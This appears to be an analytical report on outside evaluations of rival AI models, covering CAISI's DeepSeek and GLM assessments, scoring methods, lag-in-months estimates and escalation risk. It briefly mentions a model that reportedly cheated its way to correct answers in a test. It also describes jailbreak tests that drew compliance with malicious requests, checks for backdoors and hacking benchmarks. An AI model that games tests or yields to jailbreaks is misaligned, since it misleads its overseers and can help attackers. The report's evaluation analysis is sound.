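# Outside evaluations of rival AI systems and the risk of escalation from unverified findings

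## Who evaluates rival AI systems, and how a finding can lead to escalation

Governments and companies evaluate rival AI systems by testing what they can do. In the best-known recent evaluations, American and British institutions tested Chinese models. Officials and executives use the results to decide whether to restrict a foreign product, how much to spend on a domestic one and how fast to push their own development. They usually did not run the tests themselves, and often could not repeat them. An *unverified finding* is a claim about a system that the party relying on it has not been able to reproduce or independently confirm. The danger is that a government acts on an unverified finding that is wrong, and the rival responds.

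A *capability evaluation* measures what a system can do. Published evaluations often report this alongside what the system tends to do and what its developer allows it to do, which are separate matters. In September 2025 the US government released NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covers models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, which is a capability result. The testers also tried a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The 94% figure shows weak safeguards but doesn't measure how good the model's help was.

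### How a test run works

A tester starts with tasks whose results someone can check. A benchmark is a standard set of such tasks with a fixed rule for marking them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a simple one called DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing center. It has 600 chemistry questions chosen by experts and checked by doctoral-level reviewers. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best model got about 67% right.

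Many of the tests that worry governments are more complicated than question sets because they involve agents, meaning models that carry out a series of actions on their own. The tester sets a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and gives the model tools, perhaps a command line and a web browser. A program passes each of the model's commands to the machine and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or uses up its computing budget, which the tester sets as a limit on text, time, money or number of attempts. A script or a human grader then scores the result.

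*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance, and it can change a score substantially. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on a single attempt. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.2)^10, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, but a bank that fears an attacker who can retry all night should care about the second. Someone who sees 20% for a Chinese model and 89% for an American one cannot judge the gap between them without knowing the scoring rule behind each figure.

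The precision of a score also depends on the number of tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the skill being tested, a score of 67% on 600 of them has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points (roughly twice the square root of 0.67 × 0.33 / 600). With 50 tasks, the margin is about 13 points. Good agent tasks are expensive to build, so small sets are common.

*Contamination*, in which a model has seen the test questions or answers during training, makes its score too high, whereas poor elicitation makes it too low. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company withheld the DualChem data for this reason. But outsiders cannot rerun a secret test. Some of the 19 benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation were private, built by the government with universities and other agencies, so DeepSeek itself could not verify those results.

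Even with sound tasks, a grader can check the wrong thing. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A grader who checks only the final booking may mark the task as solved and miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

### Who runs the tests, and what they stand to gain

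Developers test their own models first and know them best, but they have an interest in high scores on the skills they sell and low scores on dangers that might delay a release. How much they disclose varies. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former head of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, claims that American developers test rigorously and publish extensive documentation while Chinese developers do neither. The claim is sweeping, and its author wants restrictions on Chinese models. But if it is even roughly right, it partly explains why assessments of Chinese models depend so heavily on outsiders' tests.

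A competing developer has the skill to test a rival's model, but also the most obvious stake in the result. An American company can use a finding that a Chinese model is far behind to promote its own products, or a finding that it is close behind to argue for tighter export controls. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, as writing that democracies should keep their AI lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Anthropic may test Chinese models with complete honesty, but readers should know that its chief executive has a position on the policy that the tests inform.

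Governments have also built their own institutes. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration reorganised it in June 2025. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* tells CAISI to lead assessments of the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and to look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' models. It also tells CAISI to represent US interests abroad and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. CAISI is therefore expected both to measure the gap between American and rival AI and to help widen it, at least in standards. This dual role does not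 make its findings wrong, but it gives a Chinese reader a reason to doubt them that better methods will not remove.

In 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page is nearly word for word the old one, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the center's work on Chinese models appeared under the older name. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the center was small, with $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that, according to two unnamed former officials, it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute its findings, while others expect the arrangement to bring it prominence and perhaps money. The Associated Press also reported that the center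 had stopped publishing its research. According to NIST, it still issues guidance on topics such as incident response, but this guidance does not include results for particular models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart. It reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. In July 2026, the prime minister moved it from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). AISI tests leading models before and after release and advises British and allied officials. It has less reason than CAISI to favour an American product over a Chinese one, but it gets its early access to models from the large American developers and could lose that access if they take offence.

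The remaining evaluators are private. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, based on the time a skilled person would need. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks trends in AI and combines many benchmark results into a single index of capability. Irregular, a security company whose clients include AI developers, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Such firms and nonprofits come closest to *third-party evaluation*, an assessment made by neither the system's developer nor the party that acts on the result. By that definition, CAISI is a third party for a Japanese ministry reading its reports, but not really for the Commerce Department. The weakness of private evaluators is that they depend on AI companies. The Associated Press notes that the large companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

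### What a tester can reach

How much one can conclude from a finding depends heavily on the tester's access to the model. With an *open-weight model*, outsiders can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the system on their own machines. They can repeat a test as often as they like, change the settings, or retrain the model to remove its refusals, all without the developer's knowledge. A sceptic in another country can run the same test and compare results. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, release models in this form, which is the main reason so many findings about Chinese AI have been published. As the Just Security article points out, no prohibition can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

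A *closed model* is one that outsiders can reach only through its developer's service, or not at all. A tester who pays for the service sends questions and receives answers. Filters may sit between the tester and the model, and the developer can change the model during a test or close the account. Developers can also grant deeper access. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

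No Chinese developer has a published agreement of this kind with CAISI. American testers have no access to unreleased Chinese models or military systems, so they have to infer what those systems can do. An official in Washington may therefore know about the strongest unreleased American systems but only about the Chinese systems that have been released. If a Chinese laboratory is holding back a better model, the official will overestimate the American lead. Public comparisons avoid part of this problem by comparing only released models, but a military planner wants to know what the laboratories have developed, whether or not they have released it.

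### From measurement to reaction

*Escalation* is a step that raises the intensity or stakes of a rivalry, ranging from sanctions and faster development to sabotage and armed attack. A test can lead to escalation only through a series of human actions. Someone measures a system, someone turns the measurement into a headline, a government or company makes a decision, and the rival reacts to the decision as it understands it. An error can enter at any of these points, and people further along can rarely see where it did.

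Weak elicitation makes a rival's system look less capable than it is, and contamination makes it look more capable. Results also go out of date. The AI Security Institute tested recent open-weight models from China on cyber tasks and found that they performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. A minister who still relied on the earlier figure would be wrong, even if it was accurate when measured.

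Qualifications tend to disappear in headlines, and the DeepSeek evaluation is a fair example because the headline claims and the detailed results appear on the same page. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and reported gaps that varied in size by task. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST also overstates the cost result in its summary. It writes that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American models, but the underlying result covers only one American model, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

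Journalists also repeat estimates without their conditions. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* describes Chinese models as falling behind "by up to nine months". In the article, the nine-month gap depends on whether tighter defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) slow Chinese laboratories further. The article also cites an Epoch AI comparison of two current models that found a gap of six to seven months. Most readers will remember the number in the headline, which is only a possible future gap. Estimates of lag in months are prone to this, and people also repeat the eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 without its conditions.

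Decisions about rival AI systems also draw on considerations that no test measured. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese models. They urged a ban on the models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This may well be true, since a backdoor is meant to stay hidden, but a clean test result would then not reassure people who believe it. Part of the evidence is also in a classified annex that neither the public nor China can examine.

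Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy at the institute GovAI, goes further and argues that benchmarks hardly influence American decisions. She writes that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind, but people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or winning. When she asked there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If she is right, better measurement alone will fix less than evaluators hope. However, her evidence on this point is partly a round of conversations, and the DeepSeek case suggests that officials do use test results when the results suit them. Officials can also hold results back. The Just Security author recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results were held up for months while the department's leadership hesitated.

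Caveats do sometimes reach decision-makers. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He repeated the institute's admission that it remained "highly uncertain", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. But his warning was about AI in general, and an official has less reason to include such doubts when the subject is a rival.

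The rival sees the decision and the headline and has to guess at the intention. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release. The Chinese editors warned readers that the "security threats" in it ultimately serve to lobby the American government into suppressing China. They are commentators and do not speak for Beijing, but their suspicion has some basis. The Just Security author, who has written for the same think tank, hopes that joint testing with allies would make restrictions harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism. In the same article, he presents test results as the evidence for restrictions and calls for the United States to "go on offense against China's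 AI developers".

A Chinese official who read both texts could reasonably conclude that an American evaluation is the first step toward sanctions, even when the testers only wanted to know how well a model writes code. He might act on that belief even if it were wrong, for instance by pressing laboratories to move faster or to stop publishing weights. If they stopped publishing weights, American testers would lose the one form of access that a developer cannot withdraw, and they would have less evidence for their next estimate of Chinese capability.

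## Reading a claim that a rival is months behind

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released about a week earlier, lagged about eight months behind the frontier. The frontier means the most capable publicly released models, which were American. A *capability lag* is how long ago the leading models performed as well as the tested model does now. CAISI judged that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

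This kind of lag measures how long ago American models passed the rival's current level. A minister can't use it to predict when DeepSeek will match today's best American model, although many people will hear it that way. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both the lag and the time to catch up for Kimi K3, a later Chinese model. American models had passed its level about six months before, but on current trends, Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until eleven months after that model's release.

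### How CAISI turned test results into a score

CAISI compared the models on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives the share of tasks that V4 and two American models solved, with CAISI's overall score for each model in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
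| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real code) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
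| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

The overall score comes from a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. Psychometricians call this a one-parameter model because it distinguishes tasks only by difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed results, here for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some outside the table. Unlike a plain average, this method accounts for how hard each task is and can place models tested on somewhat different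 tasks on one scale.

Under this formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI expresses ability in points, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, V4 should solve it about 7% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, V4 should still solve it about 88% of the time. The two models' scores therefore differ little on easy tasks, which is one reason their mathematics scores look so close.

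CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Of the nine benchmarks in the table, the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth of the total because each is alone in its domain, while each mathematics test counts for a fifteenth. V4 did badly on both heavily weighted benchmarks. Averaging the percentages within each domain and then across the five puts GPT-5.5 ahead of V4 by 20 percentage points. Without the cyber and abstract reasoning domains, the lead shrinks to 9 points. Equal weighting is a reasonable default, but the data don't require it. A bank worried about intrusions and a university choosing a mathematics assistant would both want different weights.

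### From points to months

CAISI estimates the lag by plotting scores against release dates and fitting a straight trend line for each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), only models that beat every earlier model from their own country count toward the line. The line starts with o1, the OpenAI model that moved the frontier to "reasoning", in which models work through a problem at length before answering.

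CAISI did not publish the slope of the American line, but we can make a rough estimate. If V4 matches GPT-5, the American frontier rose about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, the margin of ±28 points on V4's score corresponds to about half a month in either direction.

The choice of tests matters far more than sampling error. CAISI reads the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's tests therefore give a lag of about two months and CAISI's give eight, a difference roughly twelve times the sampling margin. That margin, ±28, covers only how precisely CAISI's tests measure the score, not whether they were the right tests.

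DeepSeek (2026) was more modest than this comparison suggests. Its report put V4's reasoning "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. On agent tasks, its internal tests placed V4 close to Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* quotes the three-to-six-month estimate and adds that the lag "feels further". DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree over whether the lag is three to six months or eight, a smaller gap than the one between two months and eight.

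Part of the difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's results comes from what each tested. DeepSeek included competitive programming, where V4 had the best results of any model in its comparison. CAISI left that out and included hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2, which DeepSeek had not reported. Contamination may also play a part, since developers can tune their models for well-known public tests. V4 did poorly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two benchmarks that CAISI describes as held-out. But it did just as poorly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI's July report calls a public benchmark, so it may simply be weaker at these skills.

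Elicitation probably accounts for some of the rest. Only two of CAISI's nine benchmarks also appear in DeepSeek's report. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, both reported 90% for V4. On SWE-Bench Verified, where the model works as an agent, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%. The figures for Opus 4.6 are 80.8% and 79%, so the change of set-up lowered V4's score more than the American model's. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', likely because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. It allowed each model 500,000 weighted tokens (a count that gives more weight to text the model writes than to text it reads), whereas DeepSeek allowed V4 up to 500 steps. Applying the same limits to every model, as CAISI did, is fair in one sense, but a limit can suit one model better than another.

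### The assumptions behind the number

The formula assumes that a single ability explains performance on every kind of task. If so, Opus 4.6, which is 199 points above V4, should have about three times V4's odds of success on every task. Yet V4 scored higher on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. These differences are small, and one of the mathematics tests has only 30 questions, so chance could explain any single difference. Together, they suggest that the two models have different strengths, which a single score cannot represent.

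*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds an ability scale similar to CAISI's to study AI prices, concludes that the data leave open whether capability has one dimension or several, because too few models have taken the same benchmarks. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four tools for fitting such scales across 18,000 simulated conditions. They found that the tools able to handle large benchmarks can rank AI systems unreliably when there are few systems or when their abilities are close together. CAISI had 35 models and did not name its fitting tool, so it is hard to tell how far this finding applies to its results. CAISI has also written that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. By July it was fitting a separate scale for cyber capability, and GLM-5.2, the Chinese model it tested then, matched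 a more recent American model on that scale than it did overall.

Another weakness of V4's cyber score is that the 32% in the table is partly a prediction. CAISI tested V4 on only some of the 285 hacking challenges and used the fitted formula to predict its results on the rest. It did not report how many challenges V4 attempted, and in its July table it repeated the figure without the margin of error it gave for the other models' scores. Predicting missing results is a normal use of item response theory, but the prediction is only as reliable as the single-ability assumption. For an official who wants to know whether V4 could help hackers, this score is the most relevant one but deserves less trust than the others.

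The straight trend line is also an assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses a related method to combine benchmarks, extrapolates a linear trend but warns that the pace may already have changed. According to scaling01, the pace changed when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and arguably again with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. CAISI avoids the 2024 break by starting its line at o1, but a change in late 2025 would fall in the middle of that line.

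CAISI's own scores suggest an uneven pace. If GPT-5 scored near 800 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6, at 999, was close to the frontier when it came out in February 2026, the frontier rose by about 33 points a month between those dates and by about 100 a month from February to April. An error of 28 points equals nearly a month of progress at the slower pace and about a week at the faster one. CAISI's July report draws a 95% confidence band around each trend line, but the band covers only the range of plausible straight lines, so it would not show whether the trend is curved.

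Release dates are a rough stand-in for the dates when laboratories reached a capability. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 model with a publication date of December 2024 and a release date of April 2025. A Chinese model that matched o3 would look four months further behind if the gap were measured from publication instead of release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. DeepSeek presumably also had V4 for some time before April. Equal delays would cancel out, but outsiders don't know how long DeepSeek's was, so they can't correct for any difference.

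### Objections to CAISI, and its answers

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The suspicion is reasonable given CAISI's dual role, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench or the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks to settle it.

CAISI states that it committed to its suite of benchmarks in advance and did not pick them according to the results. If so, it could not have run thirty tests and published the nine that made DeepSeek V4 look worst. But an evaluator that had tested earlier DeepSeek models could guess where the next one would struggle, and CAISI's published evaluation includes no dated list that would let outsiders confirm the commitment. By July, CAISI had also changed the suite, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding a new hacking benchmark, so its May and July lag estimates come from different sets of tests.

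CAISI also answers that it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, to rule out errors in how it ran the model. This is good evidence that V4 was working properly on CAISI's machines, but weaker evidence about the agent tests, where results also depend on CAISI's software and limits. CAISI and DeepSeek got different scores on the one agent benchmark they both ran.

The evaluation also contains results that a purely promotional report would have left out. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. On five of seven benchmarks, it also found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met its criteria for a cost comparison. Bias is much more likely in CAISI's choice of what to measure and how to weight it than in the scores themselves.

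### Whether the gap is widening

CAISI stated only that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly eight months, but several journalists reported that it had found a widening gap. The Decoder wrote that, according to CAISI, the gap between American and Chinese models "keeps widening", and contrasted this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that showed a fairly steady gap. Thorbecke (2026) made the same claim about CAISI's research in a Bloomberg article, *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once*.

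The journalists probably saw a widening gap because the vertical distance between the lines on the chart grows. That distance is measured in points, and it can grow while the lag in months stays the same. If China stays exactly eight months behind while American progress speeds up from 30 to 60 points a month, the gap doubles from 240 to 480 points. This cannot happen with two straight lines, because straight lines that spread apart in points also spread apart in months. If the lines are straight and spreading apart, the eight-month figure describes only one moment. Whether the Chinese line really is flatter depends on a small number of record-setting models.

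The choice of index can reverse the trend. When scaling01 added Kimi K3 in July, Chinese models were projected to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but not on Epoch AI's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, whereas Epoch AI's relies less on hand-picked weights and adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark.

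The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a far smaller American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), covering the same report for *Fortune*, describes the shrinking gap as one in Arena scores, which come from users voting on pairs of answers. If the 2.7% is a difference in such scores, it has no fixed meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. For example, V4's score on CAISI's scale is 37% below GPT-5.5's, but adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut that figure to 20% without changing any of the predictions.

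Some experts expect the gap to widen for reasons unrelated to CAISI's chart. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire puts the American lead at roughly seven months and argues that it may be growing because American companies use AI to speed up their own research. This is plausible, but it is a forecast, and McGuire also credits export controls for the present lead and wants them tightened. His seven-month figure, which a colleague repeats in the same article, comes from existing estimates and should not count as separate confirmation of CAISI's eight-month estimate.

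On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. An eight-month lag for V4 is well within that range, so on its own it is not evidence that the gap is widening.

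## Comparing several tests of the same foreign model

CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 came from one evaluator. A later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, allows a better comparison because at least six organisations have published results on how well it carries out cyberattacks. Its developer, the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), announced it on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

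The results appear to contradict each other. Z.ai reports on its model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building attacks on known software flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the same benchmark and got complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for its own Mythos Preview. Irregular found that the model could complete three of 13 simulated attack scenarios (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

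The estimates of lag also differ. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the British one, also ran ExploitBench. The most detailed account of its test is 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

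| Tester | Test | What counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | Partial progress, three runs combined | 54.4% | Fable 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | Partial progress, best of three runs | about 61% | – |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench | Partial progress, one run | 52.1% | Opus 4.8: 32.6% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench | Complete attacks only | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
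| Irregular | Simulated attack scenarios | Completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set |

### Partial progress and full success

ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI's July report on the earlier GLM-5.2, a model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for each flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns up to 16 flags per flaw. The early flags are for steps such as making the program crash, and the last is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code.

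Z.ai's 54.4% is the average share of flags captured, or about 8.7 out of 16. Anthropic counted only complete successes, which is why its figure is 12%. Both figures can be right, because a model that captured half the flags on every flaw but never finished would score 50% on the first measure and zero on the second. The 54.4% is therefore easy to misread as meaning that the model breaks in about half the time.

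A company that wants to know whether an attacker could take over its machines needs the count of complete attacks. Partial scores are better for tracking progress over time, because they start to rise well before a model completes an attack.

Repeated runs also raise the score. Z.ai ran each task three times and gave the model credit for every flag it earned in any run. CAISI also made three attempts but counted only the best one, and Japan's institute made one. All else equal, Z.ai's rule would have given the highest score, since three runs combined can't have fewer flags than the best one. Yet CAISI's score was higher than Z.ai's, and the Japanese score from a single run was only two points lower. Other parts of the set-up, such as the software around the model, must account for the difference, along with some luck.

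Still, these three scores are close by the standards of this field, and they came from a Chinese company and two foreign governments. The scores for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark agree about as well: 24.4% from Z.ai, 21.4% from CAISI and 21.0% from Japan. Z.ai's claim about partial progress is therefore no longer an unverified finding. CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 above its developer's own figure, so it clearly wasn't trying to make the Chinese model look weak. (A high score for a dangerous skill can serve a political purpose too, so this doesn't show that CAISI has no bias.)

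### Different tasks and different reference models

Z.ai's own results show GLM-5.3 level with two American models at finding flaws but well behind them at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. Z.ai calls its model "state of the art" for finding vulnerabilities, but with 1,507 tasks and a single run, each score has a margin of error of almost two points, so the three models are in effect tied. The gap is real on ExploitBench, where the model has to exploit a flaw. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.0% and 76.5% on that test, more than 20 points ahead of GLM-5.3.

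Irregular's scenarios are even harder in some ways, because the model has to plan and connect many steps across several machines. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 (23%), the company's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten (90%) in a separate assessment, but The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in their own tests. The difference between 23% and 90% is not a reliable measure of the gap between the models, because nobody outside Irregular knows whether the ten scenarios were as hard as the 13.

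Measuring a lag in months also requires choosing a model to compare against. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows this for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed like Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on a long simulated attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute's "4 to 7 months" therefore combines the lags on two kinds of task. It isn't a margin of error around a single estimate, and the midpoint of five and a half months would describe neither kind of task.

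The institute treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. CAISI's July report gives the same shorter figure for cyber skills, again matching GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, but puts the model's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

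Counting back from August, a four-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with American models from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a lag of six to seven months would put it level with those from January or February, around the time of Opus 4.6. CAISI and Epoch AI thus seem to disagree about which generation of American models GLM-5.3 has reached. Anthropic's near-equal counts support the later generation, but only on one benchmark, whereas Epoch AI's index draws on several.

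The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If an evaluator dates a Chinese model by the last American model it has matched, a model slightly below Mythos Preview is dated to February and one slightly above it to April. A tiny difference in skill can therefore change the estimated lag by two months. Trend lines like CAISI's smooth out such jumps.

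Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so a criminal could not buy it in April. An evaluator who wants to know how far behind criminals are should find out when comparable skills became available to anyone, which may be later than the announcement.

### What small samples allow

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company released the model's weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on this network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it collected 32% of the flags but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws.

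The samples are too small to show that Kimi K3 can take over a small network 10% of the time or that it cannot build a complete exploit. If the true chance of a complete exploit is p, the chance of failing 41 times in a row is (1 − p)^41, which drops to 2.5% when p is 8.6%. Statisticians usually treat any higher p as incompatible with the result. Kimi K3 might well succeed on one flaw in twelve, even though it scored zero on this test.

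One success in ten leaves even more room. At the low end, the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^10, equals 2.5% when p is about 0.25%. At the high end, the chance of one success or none, (1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9, equals 2.5% when p is about 44.5%. The same calculation for other results gives these ranges:

| Result | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, complete network attack, 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
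| Strongest closed model, same attack, 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Kimi K3, complete exploits, 0 of 41 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| GLM-5.3, complete exploits in the Japanese test, 7 of 41 | 17% | 7% to 32% |
| GLM-5.3, Irregular's scenarios, 3 of 13 | 23% | 5% to 54% |

Although the ranges for one in ten and seven in ten overlap, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. For a closed model with six successes, the figure is about 6%. The average number of steps uses more of the information in each run, and Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Together these results make it very likely that Kimi K3 is weaker on this network, but its success rate remains very uncertain.

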